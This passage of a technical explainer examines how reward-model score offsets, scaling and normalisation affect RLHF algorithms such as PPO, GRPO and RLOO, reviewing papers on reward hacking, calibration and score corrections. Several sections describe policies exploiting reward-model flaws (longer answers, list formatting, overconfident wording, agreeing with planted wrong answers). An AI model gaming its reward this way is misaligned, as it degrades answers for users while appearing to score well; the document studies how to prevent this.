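because the probabilities always add up to 1. Individual samples do not average out so neatly. In the two-response example, let the policy have one adjustable number, the log odds of A. At 50%, sampling A contributes +0.5 times A's score to the gradient, and sampling B contributes −0.5 times B's score. The KL penalty contributes nothing at the start, since the policy and the reference policy are still the same.

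| Scores of A and B | Gradient if A is sampled | Gradient if B is sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |

All three rows have the same average gradient, but after adding 10 to both scores, training needs 441 samples to estimate it as precisely as one sample does with scores of 1 and 0. Algorithms subtract a baseline to reduce this noise. In this small example, subtracting the average score removes it entirely.

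In PPO, the value function has to learn the offset in each prompt's scores. Rafailov and colleagues show that the theoretical baseline is β log Z(x), which rises by exactly c when all the scores for a prompt rise by c. They argue that without this term the gradient can be noisy enough to make training unstable, and that a learned value function can be hard to optimise. Some earlier projects used the score of a human-written answer as the baseline, which estimates the term from one sample. Rafailov and colleagues were making the case for DPO, which needs no baseline, but their argument about variance does not depend on that case.

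### Do unequal task averages cause reward hacking?

Different tasks can have very different offsets. In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) found that their reward model's scores for code generation and question answering had clearly different distributions. They blamed such differences for reward hacking, in which a policy finds unintended ways to get a high score. In their account, even when the developer normalises the scores, a policy may answer factual questions in the style of code answers because code answers score higher.

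Suppose code answers average 3, factual answers average −1, and a batch contains equal numbers of each. If the algorithm subtracts only the batch average of 1, code answers have an average advantage of +2 and factual answers −2. If scores within each task have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between tasks accounts for 80% of the variance in the batch. A factual answer one point better than usual gets an advantage of −1, so training makes it less likely, while a code answer one point worse than usual gets +1 and becomes more likely. This can happen in the simplest version of the algorithm that *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes, which samples one response per prompt, so it has no group average to subtract, and normalises advantages over the whole batch.

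This does not give the policy an incentive to write code, because the policy does not choose the prompts and cannot turn a factual question into a request for code. For each factual question, the −2 is a constant, so its contribution to the gradient averages to zero. The same holds when one network handles both tasks with shared weights, because the offset averages to zero separately for each prompt.

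An identity in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the point for the fully trained policy. Let g be any trait of a response, such as 1 if it contains a block of code and 0 if not. In the notation used here, the trait's average on prompt x changes by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x),

where the covariance is taken over the reference policy's responses to that prompt. Adding c to the scores multiplies both the covariance and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the ratio stays the same. Code blocks become more common in answers to a factual question only if answers *to that question* with code blocks tend to earn higher exponentiated scores. What code earns on programming prompts does not appear in the formula.

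A different mechanism must therefore explain the effect that Peng and colleagues claim. The most likely explanation is that the reward model also scores code-like answers to factual questions too highly. This error changes how answers to the same prompt compare, so no offset correction can fix it. A developer could check for it by scoring the same factual answer with and without code formatting. Unequal spreads could also contribute by giving some tasks a lower hidden β.

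Noise from offsets is a problem and may explain part of the instability that Peng and colleagues saw. Their PPO run remained unstable when they normalised scores with a moving average, and a single moving average for all tasks would leave the +2 and −2 offsets in place. But in their ordinary PPO run, the reward-model score rose while the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell. Noise alone should not raise the score, so this pattern suggests errors within prompts. Leftover offsets also don't always ruin a run. Hu and colleagues trained on 20,000 diverse prompts with only batch-level normalisation and nearly matched GRPO on a chat benchmark.

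The zero-average argument does not hold exactly in PPO, because clipping drops some samples from the update. Reusing a batch for several steps also repeats any noise it contains. Both effects are good reasons to remove offsets, but neither creates a systematic preference for the style of the higher-scoring task.

### What group normalisation removes

An algorithm can remove the offset without a value function by generating several responses per prompt and comparing their scores. ReMax, another algorithm that Hu and colleagues describe, subtracts the score of the response that the policy produces by always picking its most probable next token. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other sampled responses. Both subtractions cancel any constant added to all of a prompt's scores, but not a factor that multiplies them.

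GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes the stretch as well. If the reward model multiplies a prompt's scores by a positive number a and adds c, the group's mean m and standard deviation s change with them:

((a·r + c) − (a·m + c)) / (a·s) = (r − m) / s.

The small constant δ makes this slightly inexact. Because the division happens separately for each prompt, it also corrects stretching that differs between prompts, which no single β can do.

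However, dividing a group's scores by their standard deviation, s, removes the size of the gap between responses, whether the gap reflects a real difference in quality or the reward model's exaggeration. If a group contains equal numbers of A and B, their advantages are +1 and −1 whether the gap is 5 or 0.01. In the GRPO objective given in *SRPO* (2025), the KL term is outside the normalised advantage, so dividing the scores by s has the same effect as multiplying β by s. With a nominal β of 0.1, the effective β is 0.1 for a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.01 for a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. Group normalisation thus replaces the hidden β that comes from the reward model's errors with one that depends on the spread of the responses' scores, and the penalty is weakest, relative to the original scores, where that spread is smallest.

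### What the division adds

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why near-ties are a problem with learned rewards. It treats each score as true quality plus noise, so the variance of the scores within a group is roughly the variance of quality plus the variance of the noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows its size after division by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

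| Spread of true quality | Spread of scores | Quality after division | Noise after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

In the last row the responses are almost equally good, and noise makes up 94% of the variance. This prompt would otherwise contribute a small, noisy update, but the division makes that update as large as one from a prompt whose responses really differ in quality. Li and colleagues conclude that normalisation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. Their experiments with and without normalisation belong with the other corrections applied after reward-model training.

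When a group's standard deviation approaches zero, its normalised advantages stay bounded, because the differences from the mean shrink too. In a group of k responses, no advantage can exceed the square root of k − 1, which is 1.7 for four responses and 2.6 for eight. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate the danger when they warn that advantages explode. The noise grows to the size of an ordinary signal, but no further. Their remedy does address this problem. In the version for several responses per prompt, it subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so the advantages in a near-tie stay small. However, the uneven stretching remains.

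Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing rewards by each group's standard deviation. They study rewards of 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones, with no KL penalty. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). They prove that the variance limits the curvature of the objective, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Larger steps are safe where the curvature is low, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the step, by a factor of 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.99. Under further assumptions, including exact gradients and questions that do not interfere with one another, they prove a better bound on how fast training converges.

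This result does not contradict Li and colleagues, since a small spread means something different in each setting. With checkable answers, it means that the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, and even a rare success is real. With a learned reward, it may mean only that the responses are equally good. The size of the correction also differs. As Ge and colleagues observe, eight responses with 0-or-1 rewards give a multiplier between 2 and 3 whenever the group contains both right and wrong answers, so dividing by the standard deviation can weight one prompt at most 1.5 times as heavily as another. Learned scores have no such limit, and groups with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 get multipliers of 1 and 100. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists a GRPO variant that drops the division because dividing favours prompts with low reward variance.

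The same survey describes a complication when developers add several rewards together. If helpfulness scores range over ten points and style scores over one, normalising their sum leaves helpfulness dominant. A variant called GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them.

### Which methods are sensitive to which changes

Nonlinear changes to the scores affect even GRPO. The four bread answers, with scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, had a mean of 1.0, so the third answer had an advantage of zero. Replacing each score r with exp(r) keeps the order but changes the third answer's advantage to −0.27, so training now makes that answer less likely. GRPO depends on order alone only in groups of two, where the advantages are always +1 and −1.

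The effect of stretching the scores also depends on where the KL penalty is applied. The single-response version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the penalty from the score before normalising, so the division rescales both and a stretched score still outweighs the penalty. The version with group means keeps the penalty separate, so dividing by the batch's standard deviation removes a stretch common to all prompts. Without a penalty, a common stretch changes only the size of the steps, and Ge and colleagues note that AdamW, the usual optimiser, largely absorbs such a constant factor.

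The table assumes a KL penalty unless otherwise noted. For comparison, it includes best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores.

| Method | Offset per prompt | Same stretch for all prompts | Different stretch per prompt | Monotone change that bends the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal policy, with KL penalty | No effect | Changes effective β | Gives each prompt its own β | Changes the best policy |
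| Ideal policy, no KL penalty | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| PPO with a value function | Adds noise until the value function learns it | Changes effective β | Gives each prompt its own β | Changes the advantages |
| REINFORCE++, one response per prompt | Adds noise | Changes effective β | Gives each prompt its own β | Changes the advantages |
| ReMax and RLOO | No effect | Changes effective β | Gives each prompt its own β | Changes the advantages |
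| REINFORCE++, group mean and batch standard deviation | No effect | No effect | Gives each prompt its own β | Changes the advantages |
| GRPO | No effect | No effect | No effect | Changes the advantages, except in groups of two |
| Best-of-N | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

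## Can a reward model be trained to give calibrated scores, and is reinforcement learning then steadier?

A developer can add terms to the Bradley-Terry loss that fix the zero point of each prompt's scores and limit how large the scores grow, instead of leaving both problems to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

### The Advantage Model

In 2023 Peng and colleagues, at Tencent's AI laboratory, proposed scoring a response by how far it exceeds what the policy usually achieves on the same prompt. Their Advantage Model gives the score

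a(x, y) = r(x, y) − e(x),

where e(x) is the average reward of the current policy's responses to prompt x. If the policy's bread answers average 1.2, response A, with a reward of 2.0, scores 0.8. An exact average would require every possible answer, so a learned function of the prompt estimates it. Comparison data usually includes answers from older policies, and the full formula weights those by how much likelier the current policy is to write them.

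Subtracting e(x) would change nothing in ordinary training, because it cancels within a pair. The loss therefore has two extra terms, which Peng and colleagues call the bounding loss:

−log σ(a_w − a_l) − log σ(m − a_w) − log σ(m + a_l).

Here a_w and a_l are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and m is a margin, which is 2.5 in all the experiments. The extra terms grow when the chosen response scores above m or the rejected one below −m. Adding 100 to both bread scores leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but raises the bounding loss by about 98. For any gap between the two scores, the bounding loss is lowest when they are equally far above and below zero, so it gives each prompt a zero point. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) also claims that rewards averaging about zero on every prompt help stabilise training across prompts.

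The bounding loss limits the gap as well. Take one pair with scores of g/2 and −g/2. The slope of the whole loss as g changes is

σ(g/2 − m) − σ(−g),

which reaches zero at g = 2m/3, or 1.67. Training therefore stops widening the gap at a forecast of 84%, where the Bradley-Terry loss would carry on.

This cap comes from the choice of m, not from the labellers. The table shows the result of minimising each loss if a very large number of people had judged the pair and the network could give the two responses any scores.

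| Share who prefer A | Forecast, Bradley-Terry loss | Forecast, with bounding loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% | 78% |
| 100% | approaches 100% | 84% |

With that many labels, the ordinary loss would already be calibrated, and the bounding loss would make the forecasts underconfident. The bounding loss can improve calibration only by offsetting overconfidence from another cause, such as having one label per pair. How well the two errors cancel depends on m. Peng and colleagues suspect that the best margin varies with the difficulty of the prompt, but left this for later work.

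The errors partly cancelled in Peng and colleagues' data. They trained an ordinary reward model and an Advantage Model, each with 7 billion parameters. On HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the ordinary model had an ECE of 4.70% and the Advantage Model 3.48%, with nearly the same accuracy (69.25% and 69.43%). On in-house Chinese data, the ECEs were 5.35% and 3.83%, and the accuracies were 74.75% and 75.28%. The ordinary model was overconfident over most of its range. The Advantage Model's scores also kept a stable spread across tasks, as intended.

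### A better scale or a gentler push?

Peng and colleagues then trained a policy with 176 billion parameters for 100 PPO steps against each reward model. They used GPT-4 to compare each trained policy's answers with the starting model's on new prompts and, to check for lost skills, on 1,704 examples from the supervised fine-tuning data.

| Test set | Reward model | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
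| New prompts | Ordinary | 12.72% | 12.62% | 74.66% |
| New prompts | Advantage Model | 14.87% | 10.38% | 74.74% |
| Retained skills | Ordinary | 16.87% | 29.28% | 53.84% |
| Retained skills | Advantage Model | 9.70% | 8.44% | 81.86% |

Losses on the retained skills fell by more than two-thirds, which is a large change to attribute to an improvement of about 1.5 points in ECE. Wins also fell, from 16.87% to 9.70%, and ties rose from 54% to 82%. The policy trained with the Advantage Model seems to have changed its answers less, which would reduce both wins and losses.

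Shrinking the scores, as the bounding loss does, has the same effect as a larger β. If the ordinary model gave a clear pair a gap of 3.3 and the Advantage Model gave it 1.67, the policy would receive about half the reward signal from that pair. Peng and colleagues report neither β nor the KL divergence of either run, so their results can't show whether any benefit came from a better scale or from a weaker reward signal.

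Some of the results favour the Advantage Model. On new prompts, its policy had more wins and fewer losses than the other policy, and the same share of ties. If it had only moved less everywhere, ties should have risen there as well. On the retained skills, it won 53% of the comparisons that were not ties, up from 37%. But over-optimisation sets in as a policy moves further from its starting point, so a policy that stops early can also have a better ratio of wins to losses.

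Peng and colleagues' additional remedy, selective rehearsal, supports the same conclusion. It adds a small supervised loss on high-scoring answers that the starting policy wrote to a varied set of prompts. It lowered losses on the retained skills only slightly further, to 7.95%. They suggest viewing it as a heavier KL penalty on the most important examples.

A fair test would train policies against both reward models at several values of β and compare their quality at equal KL divergence. A test needing less compute would divide the ordinary model's scores by a constant so that their spread matched the Advantage Model's, then run PPO again. If that run was as steady as the Advantage Model's, a larger β would have been enough. The moving-average baseline was also unstable, but it could serve as such a test only if its normalisation divided the scores by their spread, and Peng and colleagues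 don't specify whether it did.

Causation can also run the other way, with restraint on the policy improving the reward model's performance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a summarisation experiment that trained a small Qwen policy with a penalty on the size of its gradient. Stronger penalties led to a lower Bradley-Terry loss for the reward model on 4,096 pairs labelled by a gold reward model. With a strong penalty, the loss fell below its starting value, which did not happen with a KL penalty or reference resets. Good reward-model predictions at the end of a steady run may therefore be a result of the steadiness. The experiment also suggests that the kind of restraint matters as well as the amount.

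### Centring the scores of a batch

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, propose a simpler addition, called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (average score in the batch)².

If a batch contains bread answers scoring 2.0 and 0.5 and tax answers scoring 3.0 and 2.5, the average score is 2.0 and the penalty is 4λ. Subtracting 2.0 from every score removes the penalty without changing the gap between the two bread answers or between the two tax answers.

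Hong and colleagues want to stop reward models from getting worse on unfamiliar prompts and responses as training continues, a problem they call over-optimisation, although it is closer to overfitting. A reward model's score is the product of its final layer's weights and a hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. In their experiments, the length of the weight vector stayed near 1 throughout training, so gaps between scores could grow only through the hidden states, which moved further apart. They argue that the resulting spread in the lengths of the hidden states makes scores unreliable on new data. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) also studies how the distance between hidden states affects Bradley-Terry updates, and proposes a normalised loss, NormBT.

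The paper says that the penalty pulls hardest on the most extreme scores, and prints a gradient proportional to each response's own score. That gradient does not follow from the printed loss. The derivative of the squared average with respect to any one score is

(average score in the batch) / (number of pairs in the batch),

which is the same for every response. A batch with scores of 50 and −50 incurs no penalty at all. The printed gradient would belong to a penalty on the average of the *squared* scores, which really would restrain extremes.

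The squared average does have a subtler effect over many random batches. Its expected value is

(overall average)² + (variance of the pairs' midpoints) / (number of pairs in a batch),

where a pair's midpoint is the average of its two scores. Training therefore pulls the midpoints of all prompts weakly towards zero, much as the Advantage Model does. The gap within a pair appears nowhere in the expression, so the penalty does not directly correct overconfidence. Hong and colleagues did measure a much narrower spread of hidden-state lengths with the penalty. Either it works indirectly, through the weights that all prompts share, or their code differs from the formula.

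ArmoRM, a public reward model, stood in for true preferences in the tests. The training set had 51,200 pairs of answers from 17 language models. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between an ordinary reward model's ranking and ArmoRM's was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the answers also came from unfamiliar language models. The penalty gave the best agreement in every setting. A loss that pushed chosen scores further up and rejected scores further down, the reverse of Peng's bounding loss, did worse than the ordinary loss. Dividing each gap by the combined size of the pair's two scores also did worse, although it caps every forecast at 80%, so limiting the forecasts is evidently not enough to improve a reward model.

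Hong and colleagues next used RLOO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each kind of reward model. The ArmoRM score stopped improving in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalised one. The ordinary run also needed an early jump in KL divergence to make its first gains, while the other run progressed smoothly.

Centring the scores cannot have caused this directly, because any offset cancels out in RLOO. Better ranking of the policy's answers is a likelier cause, though a change in the size of the gaps between scores could also have contributed. The plots show the ArmoRM score against training time, not KL divergence, so they don't establish how far each reward model moved the policy. However, both policies ended up far from the reference policy, with KL divergences of roughly 15 or more, so the penalty did not work simply by keeping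 the policy close to the reference.

In a larger test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on the hard pairs of the RM-Bench benchmark from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on the easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at 70%. Hong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that accuracy on hard pairs better predicts how well a policy will turn out.

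Hong and colleagues chose a weaker setting for the final policy. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, was 9.02%, against 8.41% with the ordinary reward model. The "7% increase" in their abstract is the relative size of this 0.61-point difference, which is too small to separate two single runs. The effect on length was clearer, with answers 39% shorter. If the penalty weakened a bias towards long answers, that would explain both the shorter answers and the trade-off between easy and hard pairs. It would be a real improvement in how the scores rank answers, but not in their calibration. They judged their reward models by accuracy and rank agreement, neither of which measures probability calibration.

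*BaseReward* (2025), which develops reward models for images as well as text, tested a centring penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores but left it out of its default recipe. Lambert observes that many regularisers besides the KL penalty appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to the comparison needed after Peng's and Hong's results, since it tracks gold reward as KL divergence grows. Its reward model builds the score from a sparse set of non-negative factors and treats them as uncertain, which is meant to prevent overconfidence on noisy labels. As KL divergence increased, an ordinary model's score drifted away from the gold reward, while the new model's score continued to track it. This is evidence against weaker optimization pressure being the whole explanation.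 The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because the new model also ranked answers differently. The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench's hard pairs fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

### Reward models and stated confidence

"Reward calibration" also has a quite different meaning, which concerns the policy's stated confidence in its answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Models trained with PPO or DPO gave high ratings far more consistently than the same models did before preference training.

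Leng and colleagues traced this to the reward models. They took answers from RewardBench, made one version of each with a random high confidence rating (7 to 10) and another with a random low one (0 to 3), and scored both with ArmoRM. The high-confidence version scored higher for 2,884 of 2,973 good answers and 2,598 of 2,972 bad ones. Without ratings, ArmoRM picked the better of two answers 92% of the time, but this fell to 41% when the better answer had a low rating and the worse one had a high rating.

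Their method PPO-M retrains an existing reward model before PPO. Each response appears with a high rating, h, and with a low one, l, and the loss is

−log σ(R(y_w, h) − R(y_w, l)) − log σ(R(y_l, l) − R(y_l, h)).

The method trains the reward model to score chosen responses higher when they express confidence and rejected responses higher when they express doubt. The training loss has no term comparing the chosen response with the rejected one, so the method starts from a reward model that can already rank them. After retraining, a Llama-based reward model scored the confident version of a bad answer higher 38% of the time, down from 94%, and its accuracy on answers without ratings was almost unchanged.

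PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. It removes the rating from the answer, obtains the score r, and pays the policy

r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and r̄ is a running average of past scores. The formula simplifies to r̄ + 2s(r − r̄), so confidence works like the stake in a bet. With a running average of 1.2, an answer scoring 2.0 earns 2.64 if the policy states 90% confidence and 1.36 if it states 10%.

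This rule does not encourage honest probabilities. The reward is linear in s, so the best choice is full confidence whenever the policy expects to beat the average and zero confidence whenever it expects to fall short. A policy that estimates a 70% chance of being right gains nothing by reporting 70%. With a reward based on the Brier score, the best choice would instead be to report the true chance of being right.

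The shared average also makes offsets between tasks harmful. In the earlier example, code answers average 3, factual answers average −1, and the running average is 1. A factual answer scoring 0 is better than the average factual answer, but the policy receives a reward of 1 for stating no confidence and −1 for stating full confidence. PPO-C multiplies the offset by the stated confidence, which varies between answers, so the offset no longer cancels.

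The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The ECE and accuracy are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the model reasoning before it answers. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard test general helpfulness.

| Training | ECE | Accuracy | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 43.7% | 54.8% | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| PPO | 25.7% | 73.9% | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 25.5% | 74.3% | 7.81 | 13.4 |
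| PPO-M | 19.1% | 77.0% | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 15.5% | 76.4% | 7.87 | 13.7 |

PPO-M lowered the ECE by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with PPO on the same prompts, where a quarter of the single-turn questions asked for a confidence rating. This PPO run is the right baseline because it differs from PPO-M only in the reward model. The baseline's ECE of 25.5% is almost exactly its error rate, as expected when stated confidence is always close to 100%. In that case, each extra point of accuracy lowers the ECE by one point, so 2.73 of the 6.44 points come from more correct answers. The remaining 3.7 points correspond to a fall in average stated confidence from nearly 100% to about 96%.

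The ratings are still a poor guide to which answers are right. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one (counting ties as half) was 50% for the baseline, 55% for PPO-M and 56% for PPO-C. PPO-M was also no better calibrated than plain PPO on professional knowledge questions answered with reasoning, where both had an ECE of 43%.

Leng and colleagues added the same confidence terms to DPO and got better results on this measure. On GSM8K with reasoning, a Mistral model's ECE fell from 41.8% to 18.9%, and the chance that the correct answer had the higher rating rose from 53% to 72%. But on SciQ's science questions, ordinary DPO on the same extra data gave a lower ECE than DPO with the confidence terms.

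All these figures measure the confidence of the finished policy, not the stability of training. A run whose KL divergence swings wildly could still produce a policy with accurate confidence ratings, and a smooth run can produce one that always gives the maximum rating. PPO-M and PPO-C correct a particular bias in the reward, so their success is not evidence that calibrated reward gaps make reinforcement learning steadier.

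A bad reward does not always worsen the policy's calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, rewarding it for agreeing with planted wrong answers and adding a bonus for confident wording. ECE, measured on the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice options rather than on stated ratings, rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which was not a statistically significant change (p = 0.38).

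## Can scores be corrected after the reward model has been trained?

Retraining a reward model takes compute and often new comparisons. A less demanding option is to leave the model unchanged and adjust each score before the reinforcement learning algorithm uses it. Most of these corrections use only the scores and preserve the order of the responses to each prompt. They can move the zero point, shrink the gaps between scores or flatten part of the scale, but they can't move a good answer above a bad one that the reward model scored higher. Correcting the order requires information beyond the scores, such as the length of each answer or another model's rating.

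Suppose the policy writes five answers to the bread question, and the reward model scores them −1, 1, 2, 3 and 6. The reference policy's answers to the same question have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it would almost never write an answer that scores 6. Either that answer is a superb explanation or it exploits a flaw in the reward model. The table shows the five scores after each of six corrections.

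| Score | Centred | Whitened | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid | Quantile | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −1.38 | −3.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.52 | −1.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.09 | −0.71 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.35 | −0.32 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.64 | −0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2 |

### Centring and whitening

Centring subtracts a reference score:

r(x, y) − r_ref.

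OpenAI's researchers subtracted the average score of human-written reference answers, first in their work on summarisation and then for InstructGPT, using the same constant for all prompts. A per-prompt version scores some of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average, which is 1 in the example. This removes each prompt's offset and loses only the absolute level of the scores.

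Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, trained a policy with PPO on scores centred for each prompt and found no difference from training on raw scores. The theory predicts this for the ideal policy. PPO's value function had apparently learned each prompt's offset well enough that removing it made no difference.

Whitening also divides by the spread of the scores in a batch:

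(r − μ) / s,

where μ is the batch's mean and s its standard deviation. Meta whitened the scores for Llama 2 in 2023. The division repairs a stretch that all prompts share, so a developer can switch to a reward model with larger scores without choosing a new β. In exchange, whitening discards the units of the scores, and one extreme score can affect all the others. Without the 6, the standard deviation of the example would be 1.48 instead of 2.32, and the gap between the answers scoring 1 and 3 would be 1.35 instead of 0.86. Since whitening is linear, the step from 3 to 6 also stays one and a half times as large as the step from −1 to 1. If the 6 comes from a flaw in the reward model, the policy still has every reason to exploit it.

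### Flattening the top of the scale

Wang and colleagues derived a different correction from a stated goal. Call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. They wanted the trained policy's probabilities to be proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · P(good)^(1/β),

so that at a β of 1 the policy writes what the reference policy would write if it produced only good answers. Under a KL penalty, the best policy for a reward u has probabilities proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(u/β). The two expressions match when u is log P(good). The Bradley-Terry model gives P(good) as the sigmoid of a gap, and the corrected reward is therefore

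u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

If people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores with a β of 1 multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 10. Training on the corrected reward multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably distinguish two such answers, so the tenfold shift would mostly amplify noise.

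For helpfulness, they set the reference score at the 85th percentile of scores for the reference policy's answers to the prompt, which is 2.04 in the bread example. Well below that point, the corrected reward rises almost one for one with the score, and above it, the reward soon levels off. Raising the score from −1 to 1 adds 1.74 to the corrected reward, while raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.30. The correction therefore keeps nearly all of the difference between poor answers but discards most of the difference between very good ones.

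Centring achieved nothing alone, but it is essential when using the log-sigmoid. Adding 100 to all the bread scores without moving the reference would push every answer onto the flat part of the curve, where the policy has nothing to learn. When Wang and colleagues applied the log-sigmoid with a reference score of 0 for every prompt, the results were worse than with raw scores.

Their main experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a reward model with 220 million parameters and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. They repeated the PPO runs at many values of β and plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the starting policy. The corrected reward gave a higher win rate at every KL divergence, whether a larger reward model or a larger PaLM 2 model judged the answers. Because the gain holds at equal KL divergence, it cannot be explained by the corrected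 reward moving the policy less. Peng and colleagues' evaluation of their Advantage Model lacked this comparison.

A better explanation is that the policy moved the same distance from its starting point but toward different answers. At roughly equal KL divergence, the policy trained on corrected rewards wrote fewer answers with very low or very high scores. It also used two known shortcuts less often: formatting answers as lists and advising the user to consult a professional. One of the two evaluations may overstate the benefit of the correction, because the larger reward model counted a helpful answer as a win if it beat the 85th percentile, the same threshold that training had aimed for. The PaLM 2 judge, which compared answers with ordinary samples from the starting policy, also favored the correction.

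The log-sigmoid also offers a principled way to add up several rewards. Adding two log-probabilities gives the log of the probabilities' product, so if people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, the sum is the log of the probability that an answer is good on both counts. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each count, and another has 45% on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same total, but the corrected rewards favour the first answer because its joint chance is 81%, against 45% for the second. The correction can therefore change how answers rank on the combined reward, although it keeps their order on each separate reward.

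### The preference probability as the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, dropped the logarithm and paid the policy the preference probability itself:

σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

This method is called Preference as Reward (PAR). The reference score comes from an answer that the reference policy wrote to the same prompt. By default, PAR averages the result over ten such answers, though using one worked about as well. In the bread example, with one reference answer that scores 1, the five rewards run from 0.12 to 0.99.

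Unlike the log-sigmoid, this curve flattens at both ends. Improving an answer from −1 to 0 adds 0.23 to the reward, while improving one from 1 to 2 adds 0.15. With the log-sigmoid, the improvement from −1 to 0 would add 0.62. PAR therefore rewards the policy less for improving its worst answers. Fu and colleagues accept this because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so most gaps are near zero at first, where the sigmoid is steepest.

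Gemma 2 2B was trained with PPO on about 33,000 prompts under several score corrections. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each policy's answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model, and the comparison was adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10.

| Reward for PPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
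| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

PAR came first, but the runner-up, rescaling by the minimum and maximum, is more informative. It subtracts one number from every score and divides by another, so at any moment it shifts and rescales the scores without flattening them. It still achieved nearly all of the improvement over raw scores. These runs used a β of only 0.005, and in theory dividing the scores by a range of ten points acts like raising β to 0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is always smaller than the range, shrinks the scores less, and that run collapsed. Fu and colleagues also report that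 raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores lowered the reward-model score and improved the win rate. Most of the benefit after one pass through the data therefore seems to come from optimizing the reward less aggressively.

Clipping likely failed because the ceiling depended on a moving average, which rises with the policy's scores and raises the ceiling too. A fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce reward hacking.

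The same reasoning helps reconcile Fu and colleagues' middling result for the log-sigmoid with Wang and colleagues' result. For an average answer from the reference policy, the log-sigmoid has a slope of about 0.74 and PAR has a slope of 0.25, so at the same β the log-sigmoid pushes the policy about three times as hard. Wang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, whereas Fu and colleagues compared them after equal training.

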